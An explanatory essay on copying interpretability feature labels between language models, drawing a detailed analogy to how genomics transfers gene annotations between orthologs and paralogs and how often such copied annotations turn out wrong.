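# Transferring interpretability labels between model families the way genomics transfers gene annotations

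## What is a feature label, and why copy one from another model?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. In much of the current work on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, researchers break a model's internal state into many thousands of small components, called features. They attach a short description to each, such as "legal terms and court case references". This description is a feature label. The labels apply only to the model they came from, so researchers usually start again when the next model appears. Since 2025 several groups have proposed copying the labels to the new model instead, much as biologists give a newly sequenced gene the function recorded for a similar gene in another species.

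### Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state for a given token is a list of numbers called activations. The main list that runs from layer to layer, called the residual stream, has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model popular for experiments, and thousands in larger models.

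Reading the list entry by entry, as if each were a neuron with one job, works for some neurons but not others. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, often succeeded with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, where they found neurons for curves and for dog heads. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing obvious in common. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give the usual explanation, superposition. A network represents more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over many neurons, which works as long as only a few properties occur at once. On this view, the unit worth describing is a direction, a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, which is what Olah and colleagues call a feature.

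To find the directions, researchers train a second, much smaller network on the activations of the finished model. This is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it by two equations, which in simplified letters read:

f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activations x, a list of n numbers, by a matrix E, adds a constant b, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The output f is a much longer list of M numbers. The simplest version of σ sets negative values to zero; later versions keep only the K largest values, or only those above a learned threshold. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies f by a matrix D and adds a constant c to get x̂, an approximation of x. The columns of D are the dictionary, a set of M directions. The SAE rebuilds each x by adding up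 a few of these directions in the amounts that f specifies.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which balances two parts. One is the squared distance between x and x̂. The other grows with the number, or the total size, of the non-zero entries in f, and so favours reconstructions from few pieces. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses SAEs in which fewer than 60 of as many as 131,000 entries are non-zero at a time.

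Paulo and colleagues, like many others, call the dictionary entries features. McDougall and colleagues prefer "latents", to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the concepts that the model itself supposedly uses. Their caution is fair, since the two equations don't guarantee that the latents match those concepts. Still, the best entries are very specific. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that is active almost only on apostrophes. When they removed it from the activations, the score for "s" as the next token fell more than that of any other token, as you would expect from a component that helps the model write "let's" or a possessive.

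### How a label gets written

Nobody can read a million dictionary entries by hand, so a second language model writes the labels. OpenAI researchers introduced the method in 2023 for single neurons, and Paulo and colleagues built an open pipeline that applies it to SAEs. They run 10 million tokens of ordinary text through the model being studied and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they pick 40 passages of 32 tokens, mark the tokens on which the feature is active and how strongly, and ask Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open chat model, what the passages have in common. For one feature, which was active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", the label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return".

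The label depends on the choice of passages. Many pipelines use only the passages that activate the feature most. Paulo and colleagues found that this gives crisp labels that describe the strongest cases well but miss much of the rest, while sampling evenly from all levels of activation can give labels too broad to mean anything. They chose to sample from a wide range of activation levels.

A score comes next. A scoring model receives the label and a set of fresh passages, and has to tell which of them activate the feature. Cunningham and colleagues used an older test, in which the scoring model predicts the strength of the activation at each token and the score is the correlation with the true values. Their results for the first five features of one layer give a fair idea of the raw material:

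| Label written by GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", with weaker activity on personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The second label reads as well as the others but predicts nothing. Anyone who copies labels will copy some like it. A later section covers how often automatic labels fail.

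Another limit is that the procedure looks at a feature's inputs, and some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues mention a feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern. A label based only on activating texts can describe those texts accurately without covering what the feature does.

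### Circuits

Features act on one another, and a set of features that together carry out one behaviour is called a circuit. Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, the model first activates features for Dallas being in Texas, and these lead to features for Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Describing a circuit therefore involves both labelling its features and stating how one drives the next, and researchers can test the stated effects with interventions like the Texas swap.

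### What each new model costs

All of this is specific to one model, and most of it to a single layer. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) write that someone has to train SAEs for each new model, generate descriptions of the SAE features, and validate those descriptions, layer by layer. They call this recurring work a "transparency tax".

Training SAEs takes a lot of computing power and storage. McDougall and colleagues trained them at three points in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which come in five sizes, and did the same for the chat-tuned version of each size. Each point has one dictionary of about 16,000 entries and another of about 256,000, so a single layer has more than 800,000 entries even at one sparsity setting. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the whole release, which includes some related tools, required storing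 about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. For its 2024 predecessor, Google DeepMind (2024) reported using about 15% of the computing power that went into training Gemma 2 9B. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that the activations from a single point in one layer of that model filled about 100 tebibytes of disk.

Labels are cheap by comparison. Paulo and colleagues put the price of labelling a million features at $200. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports a matching figure of about $0.0002 per label with GPT-4o-mini, and about $0.003 with the larger GPT-4o. More careful methods cost more. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an AI agent proposes a label, invents test cases, looks at the activations and revises the label, in four rounds. This costs $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o-mini, 34 times the price of a one-shot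 label, and as much as $0.13 with the most capable models. At that upper price, labelling a million features would cost over $100,000.

In March 2025, Anthropic estimated that it takes a few hours of human work to understand the circuits a model uses on one prompt of a few dozen words, and suggested that AI assistance might be needed to go much further.

So the economic case for copying is uneven. It is weak for one-shot labels, which anyone with an SAE can make afresh for the price of a dinner. It is a good deal stronger for the SAEs themselves, for labels that somebody has tested with care, and for circuit descriptions. The proposals differ in which of these they would save:

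- Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, still train an SAE for the new model, but start from a translated copy of a smaller relative's. Going from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, this cut the computation needed for a high-quality SAE by 30 to 50%.
- Puri and colleagues train no SAE for the new model at all. They fit a map from its activations to an SAE that already has labels, and state a saving of one to two orders of magnitude, though without a cost breakdown to support the figure.
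- Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connect each new model to a common space through a pair of small linear maps, after which it can use probes, SAE features and other tools built for that space. They restrict the offer to models that pass a compatibility test.
- Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, train one dictionary for several models and keep its labels fixed when another model joins. The newcomer still needs its own encoder, decoder and biases, which are the parts of an ordinary SAE, so what it is spared is mainly the labelling and any analysis that rests on the labels.

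Besides saving money, common labels would let a researcher study the same question in two models. When the models' dictionaries are made separately, a finding about feature 4,693 in one can't be looked up by that number in the other. Ognev and colleagues point out that a new SAE brings another set of descriptions and analyses, built around another space.

### The comparison with genomics

Biologists have faced a similar problem for decades. A gene is a stretch of DNA, and most of the genes they study encode a protein, a molecule that does some job in the cell, such as speeding up a particular chemical reaction. Sequencing a gene reveals its DNA letters but not its job, which biologists record separately as the gene's annotation. For most genes, nobody has done an experiment to find out the job, so biologists copy the annotation from a similar gene.

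The habit of comparing neural networks to biology owes much to Chris Olah, first author of *Zoom In*. His *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) compares interpretability researchers to early anatomists doing their first dissections, and the study of several networks side by side to taxonomy and comparative anatomy. It also compares features to genes, because both might be the units on which selection acts, through training in one case and evolution in the other. Elsewhere it compares neurons to genes and features to species. Olah described the text as a rough, speculative note that he might not stand by on reflection. It does not discuss copying descriptions from one network to another, which requires a more specific set of correspondences, each of them a proposal to be tested.

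| Genomics | Language models | Proposal to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gene, with the protein it encodes | Feature | Features are stable units that researchers can find again in another model, and not by-products of one SAE's training |
| Sequence similarity | Representational similarity (how alike two features' activations or directions are, once a map connects the models) | High similarity picks out the same feature |
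| Annotation | Label | A label that is true of a feature in one model is true of the matching feature in another |
| Pathway (proteins that act in sequence) | Circuit | Matching features connect to one another in the same way |

The second row poses a difficulty because models from different developers do not share an ancestor. Biologists rely on sequence similarity largely because it is evidence that two genes descend from the same ancestral gene. Models from different developers may have been trained on much of the same text, but they did not inherit their weights from each other or from a shared predecessor. Olah compared features that recur across different networks to convergent evolution, the process by which dolphins and bats developed echolocation separately.

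Models within a family can be related by descent. A chat-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so McDougall and colleagues start the SAEs for the chat-tuned Gemma 3 models from those of the base versions. Any resemblance between models from different families has to come from similar data and similar training. That might be enough for labels to transfer, but the success of copied annotations in biology isn't evidence that it is, because those annotations rely on shared descent.

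For each label, we therefore need to check whether the target model, the one without labels, has a counterpart to the feature and, if it does, whether the label also holds for that counterpart.

Two features can be a reasonable match even if the label for one doesn't fit the other. Cunningham and colleagues found three apostrophe features, one that predicts "s", one active in words like "they'll" and one active in words like "don't". Suppose a second model has a single feature for every kind of apostrophe. A matching procedure might reasonably pair it with any of the three, but any of their labels would be too narrow. Copying in the opposite direction would put the label "apostrophes" on a feature that isn't active on most of them.

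## How does genomics copy an annotation from one gene to another?

To annotate a new gene, biologists first list the known genes that resemble it, then choose which of them to copy the annotation from. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (Levy, Ouzounis and colleagues, 2005) describes these two steps. Neither step tests whether the new gene's protein performs the function in the copied annotation. Biologists infer that it probably does from the similarity of the sequences and what they know about evolution.

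### What biologists copy

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. Its function is harder to write down because several descriptions could count as the function. Punta and Ofran (2008), in *The Rough Guide to In Silico Function Prediction*, give the example of CbiF, an enzyme that transfers a methyl group from one molecule to another. This transfer is a step in making vitamin B12, which helps keep nerves and red blood cells healthy.

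Fixed vocabularies make such descriptions easier to copy and compare. Enzymes have EC numbers, whose four parts run from general to specific. An enzyme whose number starts with 3 splits molecules using water, one that starts with 3.1 does so at a particular type of bond, and all four parts together identify the reaction. The Gene Ontology, or GO, covers all genes and has separate terms for a protein's molecular function, the biological process it takes part in, and its location in the cell. A gene with a specific GO term automatically gets the more general terms above it. Feature labels are mostly free text, so researchers can't compare two of them just by counting shared terms.

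### From a sequence to a list of hits

The usual search tool is BLAST. It looks for short stretches that the new protein, called the query, shares with proteins in a database, and extends each match into an alignment. An alignment places the two sequences side by side, with gaps where one has extra amino acids.

A scoring table gives a score to each aligned pair of amino acids. In BLOSUM62, a widely used table, two aligned tryptophans score 11, because tryptophan is rare and seldom changes. Isoleucine aligned with valine, which is chemically similar, scores 3, and leucine aligned with aspartate, which is very different, scores -4. Gaps also lower the total. Percentage identity, a cruder measure, is the number of positions with the same amino acid in both sequences divided by the length of the alignment.

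A search through millions of sequences will turn up some decent scores by luck. The E-value allows for this. It is the number of hits with at least the given score that we should expect by chance:

E = m × n × 2^(−S)

Here m is the length of the query, n is the total length of the sequences in the database, and S is the bit score, a rescaled alignment score. The E-value halves with each extra bit and doubles if the database is twice as large. A hit with an E-value of 10⁻⁵ or lower would occur by chance about once in 100,000 searches.

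A tiny E-value is therefore strong evidence that two proteins are related. But nothing in the formula refers to function.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A team has sequenced a fish and wants to annotate one of its proteins, which is 300 amino acids long. They search all the proteins of the mouse, 10 million amino acids in total, and get four hits:

| Mouse protein | Length of alignment | Identity | Bit score | E-value | Recorded function |
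|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 285 | 62% | 380 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ | Oxidises ethanol |
| B | 280 | 48% | 250 | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | Oxidises retinol |
| C | 60 | 70% | 80 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Binds DNA |
| D | 160 | 24% | 30 | 3 | Transports sugar |

The team uses the cut-offs that *How far can you borrow?* (Lee and Park, 2026) used in a large test of the method: an E-value of at most 10⁻⁵ and an alignment that covers at least half of each protein. D's E-value is too high, since chance alone would produce about three hits as good. C's alignment is too short. Its 70% identity amounts to 42 matching amino acids, or 14% of the query. Many proteins consist of several domains, parts that fold and work more or less separately, and C may bind DNA with a domain that the fish protein lacks.

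That leaves A and B. The simplest rule is to copy the annotation from the best hit, so the fish protein goes into the database as an enzyme that oxidises ethanol.

### Why descent matters

Homologs are genes that descend from the same ancestral gene. Chen and Zhang (2012), in *The Ortholog Conjecture Is Untestable by the Current Gene Ontology*, explain why we might expect homologs to keep their function. Changing a gene's basic function would mean losing the old one, which usually harms the organism, so selection tends to remove such changes.

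The argument is weaker after a duplication, when an organism has two copies of a gene. One copy can keep the original function while the other gains a new one, or the two can divide the original function between them. Both copies may also stay as they were if the organism benefits from having more of the protein.

Biologists therefore distinguish two kinds of homologs. Orthologs are genes that were separated when a species split, and paralogs are genes that were separated by a duplication. Human and mouse myoglobin are orthologs. Human haemoglobin is a paralog of both, because the duplication that separated haemoglobin from myoglobin is older than the split between mice and humans. Paralogs from a duplication older than the species split are called outparalogs. If the duplication happened after the split, the copies are called inparalogs, and both are orthologs of the single gene in the other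 species.

One could similarly argue that when a base model is tuned for chat, training, like selection, is unlikely to change the role of a feature the model still depends on. This argument doesn't extend to models from different developers.

### Reciprocal best hits and family models

A quick way to look for orthologs is to run the search in both directions. Two genes are reciprocal best hits if each is the other's top hit in its species. Suppose the team searches the fish's proteins with mouse protein A, and the top hit is a second fish protein, which scores 410 bits while the first scores 380. The first fish protein and A are then not reciprocal best hits, so under this rule the team would not copy the annotation.

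Whether that decision is right depends on the history of the genes. If the duplication happened in the fish lineage, both fish proteins are orthologs of A, and the rule has excluded a legitimate source. If it happened before the fish and mouse lineages split, and the mouse later lost one of the copies, the first fish protein is only a paralog of A, and the rule has prevented a doubtful annotation transfer. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases, so biologists need a tree of the whole gene family.

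Lee and Park found that requiring reciprocal best hits, rather than copying from the best hit, raised precision (the share of reported functions that are right) and lowered recall (the share of true functions that are found) in all six species they tested. Overall performance fell most in the two plants. For plant genomes, which contain many duplicated genes, Lee and Park recommend the plain best hit or a database of ready-made ortholog groups.

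A family model uses many relatives at once. Biologists align all the known members of a protein family and record, for each position, how often each amino acid occurs and how often members have a gap. The usual form is a profile hidden Markov model, which the program HMMER and the database Pfam both use. The model scores how well a new sequence fits the family as a whole. If every known member has a histidine at position 57, a sequence without one loses many points there, while a mismatch at a position that varies freely barely lowers the score. A comparison of two sequences gives a histidine mismatch the same penalty wherever it occurs. Family models find more distant relatives than BLAST, although Levy and colleagues note that this usually brings in more false matches.

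More relatives don't automatically give a better answer. Levy and colleagues tried to recover the EC numbers of 28,088 enzymes by comparing each with all the enzymes in every class, using the score

Y = Σ S^α

where the sum runs over the bit scores S of the hits in a class. With α = 0 this simply counts hits, and with a very large α only the best hit matters. Counting hits gave 2,156 errors at their usual cut-off, whereas the best hit alone gave 126. What did improve on the best hit was to compare each enzyme's scores against all the classes with those of known enzymes, and to look at the ten most similar cases. For 96% of enzymes all ten belonged to the same class, and the error rate among these was about 0.2%, half that of the best hit at the same coverage.

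These error rates are probably too low. Altenhoff, Studer and colleagues point out in *Resolving the Ortholog Conjecture* (2012) that EC numbers come without a record of whether somebody measured the function or copied it. If many reference annotations were copied on the basis of similarity, a method based on similarity will reproduce them.

### Do orthologs really make better sources?

The ortholog conjecture is the idea that orthologs are more alike in function than paralogs. In *Special guest post discussion invitation from Matthew Hahn on ortholog conjecture paper*, Hahn (2011) says he made up the name after reading a review in which Eugene Koonin treated the idea as a conjecture. Until then, most biologists had taken the idea for granted.

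Hahn was one of the authors of the first large test, Nehrt, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *Testing the Ortholog Conjecture with Comparative Functional Genomic Data from Mammals*. They took more than 8,900 human and mouse genes with annotations drawn from published experiments, which gave them 2,579 pairs of orthologs and 21,771 pairs of paralogs. If P and Q are the sets of GO terms for two genes, their similarity is

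½ × (|P ∩ Q| / |P| + |P ∩ Q| / |Q|)

This is the average share of one gene's terms that we would get right by copying from the other.

Orthologs scored between 0.4 and 0.5 for biological process and between 0.6 and 0.7 for molecular function. Surprisingly, their average score was the same across sequence identities from 51% to 99%. Paralogs scored higher than orthologs above about 70% identity for biological process and 80% for molecular function. Paralogs within one species scored highest. Nehrt and colleagues concluded that a protein's function depends mainly on its cellular context, meaning the other molecules it works with. Two genes in the same species share that context.

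They also compared genes within families. For biological process, the closest relative by sequence was also the closest in function in only 33% of families when that relative was an ortholog, compared with 83% when it was a paralog. This contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the ortholog had to be closer in function than every paralog in the family, and the 83% is based on about 21 families.

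The more serious objection was to the annotations. Nehrt and colleagues had singled out the gene *MAP4K2*, whose human and mouse versions are 94% identical but had an annotation similarity of 5%. Thomas, Wood and colleagues (2012), in *On the Use of Gene Ontology Annotations to Assess Functional Similarity*, found that the human gene had many terms for signalling inside the cell. The mouse gene's terms were all about the transport of vesicles, small packages within the cell, because that was what the mouse experiments had studied. Nobody had shown that the mouse protein did not take part in signalling. Thomas and colleagues argued that the similarity score measures agreement between incomplete records, not between functions.

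Researchers face a similar problem when they compare copied feature labels with newly written ones. Two labels can differ because the features differ or because the labelling model was given different passages.

Altenhoff and colleagues tried to correct for the biases. They used 395,328 pairs of genes from 13 species and kept only annotations from experiments. Paralogs within a species were about 40 times as likely as orthologs to have been annotated from the same article, which makes their annotations look more alike. The team therefore excluded pairs whose articles shared an author. They also adjusted for some terms being more common in some species, and subtracted the similarity of randomly chosen pairs.

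After these corrections, orthologs were more similar in function than other homologs. In a comparison of two yeasts, the average functional similarity was 0.36 for one-to-one orthologs and 0.20 for other homologs. Across all 13 species, the difference was significant but modest. Among all homologs, sequence identity was almost unrelated to functional similarity. Nehrt and colleagues had found this only for orthologs; in their data, paralogs with more similar sequences also had more similar functions.

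Chen and Zhang doubted that any such correction could be enough. Between 2006 and 2011, as more experiments came in, the biological process annotations of human and mouse orthologs grew more similar by 14.8% a year, against 5.6% for outparalogs and 1.4% for inparalogs. It is hard to trust a result that depends so much on the year of the database. They also examined 31 pairs of orthologs with identical protein sequences whose annotations came from the same papers. Eight pairs had no annotations in common, and when Chen and Zhang read the papers, they found different experiments for the two species and plain mistakes. In four of the eight cases, an annotation marked as experimental had really been inferred from another species, which makes the test circular.

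They turned instead to gene expression, which is how active each gene is in a given tissue, and found that orthologs were more alike than paralogs. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi (2016), in *Tissue-Specificity of Gene Expression Diverges Slowly between Orthologs, and Rapidly between Paralogs*, found the same in 12 species when they measured how far each gene's activity is confined to a few tissues. The correlation was 0.74 to 0.89 between human genes and their orthologs in other four-limbed vertebrates, and much lower between human paralogs, even recent ones. Expression data avoid the gaps in the annotations, but a gene's activity in the liver is only indirect evidence of what its protein does there.

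Hahn and several colleagues returned to the question in *The ortholog conjecture revisited* (Stamboulian, Guerrero and colleagues, 2020), using annotations for over 40,000 proteins. Chen and Zhang had predicted from the trend that orthologs would overtake outparalogs in all three parts of GO by 2018, but this had not happened. Inparalogs remained slightly ahead of orthologs even after corrections for shared authors and background similarity.

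Stamboulian and colleagues separated the question of how function evolves, which they consider unsettled, from that of which genes to copy annotations from. They tested the second by hiding each protein's annotation and predicting it from the protein's relatives. Leaving out the orthologs made the predictions for human and mouse 10.2% worse, and leaving out the paralogs made them 10.0% worse. For two yeasts, the losses were 13.4% and 16.8%. They advise using every homolog with a good annotation and largely ignoring its type.

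Researchers also disagree about whether counting pairs of genes is statistically sound, since pairs from the same family share much of their history and aren't independent. Stamboulian and colleagues report that a 2018 reanalysis addressing this problem removed the support some earlier studies had found for the conjecture. *Special Care Is Needed in Applying Phylogenetic Comparative Methods to Gene Trees* (2020) cautions that the alternative methods have their own pitfalls when a tree contains duplications.

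Specialists are now fairly relaxed about whether orthologs keep their function. In *Perspectives on Orthology During the Quest for Orthologs*, which introduces a special issue on the subject, Glover and Liberles (2025) write that they often do, but not always. I think the practical result of Stamboulian and colleagues matters more to someone annotating a genome than how the argument about evolution is resolved.

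### Why no threshold is safe

It would be convenient to have a level of identity above which copying is safe. Punta and Ofran collected estimates from several groups of how often pairs of proteins share a property at a given level:

| Shared property | Sequence identity | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All four parts of the EC number | 70% | 90% |
| All four parts of the EC number | 40% | 70% |
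| All four parts, by a different method | 50% | 30% |
| First three parts of the EC number | 50% | 90% |
| First three parts of the EC number | 30% | 70% |
| Location in the cell | 70% | 90% |

The estimates differ widely because the groups used different data and measured similarity differently. But general properties are clearly conserved at lower sequence identity than exact ones. The hypothetical fish protein, which is 62% identical to its source, is probably an enzyme of the right general type, but it is much less certain that it acts on ethanol.

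A protein's overall three-dimensional shape, or fold, lasts even longer as sequences diverge, and biologists can often predict it from a relative with only 25 to 30% sequence identity. The fold depends on the broad pattern of amino acids along the whole chain, such as which ones avoid water and pack into the core, and many sequences fit the same pattern. The exact reaction an enzyme catalyzes can depend on a few amino acids at its active site. If three of these change in an enzyme of 300 amino acids, the sequence is still 99% identical and the fold may be intact, but the enzyme may catalyze a different reaction or none.

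Even when two proteins have identical sequences, an annotation copied from one to the other may be wrong. Some proteins have more than one function. For example, η-crystallin helps form the lens of the eye in several species and works as an enzyme in other tissues. Punta and Ofran conclude that no level of similarity makes it safe to copy an annotation without checking it. The source annotation may also be wrong, in which case copying it spreads the mistake even if the sequences match perfectly.

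Direct tests of whether one gene can replace another are rare. *Evaluating Pretrained Protein Language Model Embeddings as Proxies for Functional Similarity* (Shaw, Love and McWhite, 2025) collects 22 cases in which biologists deleted a yeast gene and tried replacing it with each of two related genes from humans or a plant, and only one worked. In 19 cases, the gene that worked was the one closer in sequence to the yeast gene. In one of the exceptions, the human protein that worked was 35% identical to the yeast protein and the one that failed was 38% identical. A language model trained on protein sequences picked the right gene in 21 cases, though with so few cases the improvement could be luck. Neither sequence similarity nor the model was much use where humans had many copies of the gene.

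Lee and Park have the most recent figures on how evolutionary distance affects copied annotations. They treated six well-studied species as if they had no annotations, copied annotations to each from 15 to 22 other species, and used them to find which functions were unusually common in given lists of genes. They then scored how well the results agreed with those from the species' own experiments, on a scale from 0 to 1. For biological processes in the mouse, agreement fell from 0.82 with close relatives to 0.65 with distant ones, where random sets of terms would score 0.43. For rice, it fell from 0.72 to 0.39, below the 0.51 expected at random. The sequence identity at which agreement had dropped halfway to its lowest level ranged from about 40% in three of the species to 59% in the mouse, so a cut-off that suits one species may not suit another.

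How well an annotation transferred also depended on the kind of function it described. Annotations about metabolism or making proteins held up well even between distant species, but those about development, immunity or behaviour did not. The most specific terms rarely held up, even between closely related species. If model features behave the same way, a broad label like "legal terms" should stay accurate after copying more often than a narrow one like "names of appeal-court judges".

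Langschied, Iruegas and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-level Perspective on the Evolution of Orthologs and Their Functions*, propose treating the equivalence of two orthologs as a hypothesis and testing it before copying an annotation. The test would compare the proteins' domains, their predicted structures and the molecules they interact with. Some databases already include such evidence, but people often have to assess it by hand, and copying was meant to avoid that work.

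## How often are copied gene annotations wrong, and why?

Most copied annotations never go through checks like these. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, counted nearly 185 million entries in TrEMBL, the part of the UniProt protein database that relies on automatic annotation, and curators had reviewed about 0.3% of them.

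To find out how many of the rest are wrong, researchers need a source of right answers other than the database itself. The first estimates lacked one. Several teams compared the annotations that different groups had made for the same small genome and counted the disagreements. *ENZYMAP* (2014) reports that these comparisons gave error rates from 4% to 40%. The counts set only a lower limit on the errors, because two groups that copied the same wrong entry would agree with each other.

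### Thirty-seven enzyme families with known answers

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) used 37 enzyme families that chemists had already studied in detail as their standard for correct annotations. A family here is a set of related proteins that carry out the same reaction in the same way. The 37 families came from six superfamilies, which are groups of related families that share some chemistry but carry out different reactions. For every family, experiments had identified the amino acids that the reaction depends on.

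In February 2006 the team downloaded four databases and collected the proteins annotated with one of the 37 functions, 7,255 in all. GenBank NR and TrEMBL are large archives with mostly automatic annotations. KEGG is a database of metabolic pathways, and Swiss-Prot is the hand-curated part of UniProt. The team put each protein through four tests:

1. Does the sequence match a profile hidden Markov model of the superfamily?
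2. Does it match the model of the specific family?
3. Does it have the amino acids that the reaction needs, or chemically similar ones?
4. Does it score at least as high against the family model as the lowest-scoring known member?

A protein that failed any of these counted as misannotated. The result is therefore the share of recorded functions that are wrong or unsupported, and does not cover functions that the databases left out. Schnoes and colleagues ignored qualifiers such as "putative" and "probable", so a tentative annotation counted the same as a firm one.

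In NR, TrEMBL and KEGG, the three databases without systematic hand curation, the average misannotation rate for a superfamily ranged from 5% to 63%, apart from one average of 3%. The enolase superfamily was typical in having similar rates in all three, with 24% in NR and 22% in both TrEMBL and KEGG. The crotonase superfamily varied more, with 12% in NR, 32% in TrEMBL and 46% in KEGG. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the annotations were wrong in at least one database. In the hand-curated Swiss-Prot, the rate was at or near 0% for most families but high for a few.

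The test's strictness is unlikely to explain the high misannotation rates, although the fourth step would reject a genuine family member that was more unusual than any known one. When the team loosened the cut-off, the rates in NR fell somewhat, but most of the rejected proteins in most families still failed. The team also searched the literature on 1,155 proteins it had marked as misannotated and found experiments contradicting that label for six. Other laboratories later determined the functions of 27 proteins from the set, and the test had classified 26 of them correctly.

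The choice of families matters more, because every superfamily in the set contains several families with similar sequences but different reactions, and copying from the best match is most likely to go wrong in such cases. Schnoes and colleagues say that these enzymes are probably harder to annotate than many other proteins, and that their results do not extend to the databases as a whole. Copying should be more accurate for a protein with one clear ortholog and no close paralogs. The figures of 5% to 63% are best read as error rates for difficult enzymes.

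Even among these, the rates varied widely. Within the enolase superfamily, none of the fuconate dehydratase annotations in NR were wrong, compared with 90% of those for mandelate racemase. The team found no correlation between a family's error rate and its size or sequence diversity. An average error rate for copied feature labels could likewise hide some kinds of label that are nearly always right and others that are nearly always wrong.

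Schnoes and colleagues also sorted the NR proteins by the year they were submitted. Almost none of the 1993 submissions were misannotated, but about 40% of those from 2005 were. The number of submissions had also grown, but that alone would not raise the share that was wrong. When the team drew a network of similar sequences year by year, proteins with an early wrong annotation often gained neighbours with the same wrong annotation. We would expect this pattern if people were copying the errors, but the team could not prove it because NR doesn't record where an annotation came from. Of 111 misannotated proteins the team later rechecked, only three had a corrected annotation and one had lost its annotation.

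In NR, 85% of the errors were overpredictions, meaning annotations more specific than the evidence supports. The proteins with these annotations matched the superfamily but did not match the named family well enough. They were usually enzymes of the right general kind, labeled with the name of one particular reaction. In the other 15% of errors, the protein lacked a necessary amino acid or did not belong to the superfamily.

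### An estimate for curated annotations

Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, studied a much broader range of genes, for which they had no list of correct annotations. They used the Gene Ontology annotations that curators had entered by March 2006. Each annotation has a code for the type of evidence behind it, so they could separate those based on sequence similarity from those based on experiments or other evidence.

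The method starts with pairs of similar sequences. The precision of a pair is

P = n₁ / n₂

where n₂ is the number of GO terms recorded for one sequence, and n₁ is the number of those terms that the other sequence also has. Precision falls short of 1 either because the two proteins really do different things or because the records contain errors. To tell these apart, Jones and colleagues added errors on purpose. They spoiled between 2% and 40% of the terms at random and measured the precision each time. It fell in almost a straight line:

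P = B − k × e

Here e is the share of terms they spoiled, B is the precision before they spoiled any, and k is the slope. If M is the precision that the same pairs would have with perfect records, then the error rate that was there from the start is

E = (M − B) / k

For annotations based on similarity, B was 0.305, k was 0.282 and M was about 0.443, so the estimated error rate, (M − B) / k, was 0.138 / 0.282, or 49%. For the other annotations, B was 0.758, k was 0.706 and M was between 0.851 and 0.882, which gives an error rate of 13% to 18%. The overall error rate was 28% to 30%.

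Nobody can observe M, so Jones and colleagues estimated it in two ways. For one estimate, they assumed that any two sequences sharing at least one term would share all their terms if the records were perfect. For the other, they assumed that UniProt's curators make no mistakes. The two estimates were nearly equal for the similarity-based annotations, which is encouraging, but they admit that both assumptions are crude.

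They also count a missing term as an error. A pair like human and mouse *MAP4K2*, whose records reflect different experiments, would raise the estimated error rate even if every term in both records were true. So the 49% is not the share of annotations that are false. The difference between 49% and 13–18% is more informative, because incomplete records affect both groups. Curators, rather than an unsupervised program, had entered the similarity-based annotations.

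Curators make few mistakes when they take facts from published experiments. In *Curation accuracy of model organism databases* (2014), validators checked 358 facts in EcoCyc, a database about the bacterium *E. coli*, and initially marked 8 (2.2%) as wrong. In a database about the yeast *Candida*, they initially marked 13 of 275 facts (4.7%) as wrong.

### One enzyme class in the laboratory

Neither team ran new experiments. Rembeza and Engqvist did, for a single enzyme class, EC 1.1.3.15, whose members use oxygen to oxidise small acids such as lactate. They chose it because it was medium-sized and easy to test, not because they suspected its annotations were unusually inaccurate.

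In 2017 the enzyme database BRENDA listed 1,058 different complete sequences in the class, but only 17 had experimental support. Of those 17, 14 came from eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals, although over 90% of the class was bacterial. About 79% of the listed sequences had less than 25% sequence identity with the closest of the 17, and only 22.5% contained the domain that all known members share.

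Rembeza and Engqvist picked 122 sequences from across the class and made the proteins in *E. coli*. Of these, 65 dissolved well enough to test. They tried each with six acids and checked whether it produced hydrogen peroxide, as a member of the class should.

- Of the 24 proteins with the usual domain, 14 were active.
- Of the 41 without it, six oxidised only L-2-hydroxyglutarate, whereas known members of the class accept many acids. The rest were inactive or had no consistent preference. Further tests on this group revealed three more activities that belong to other enzyme classes.

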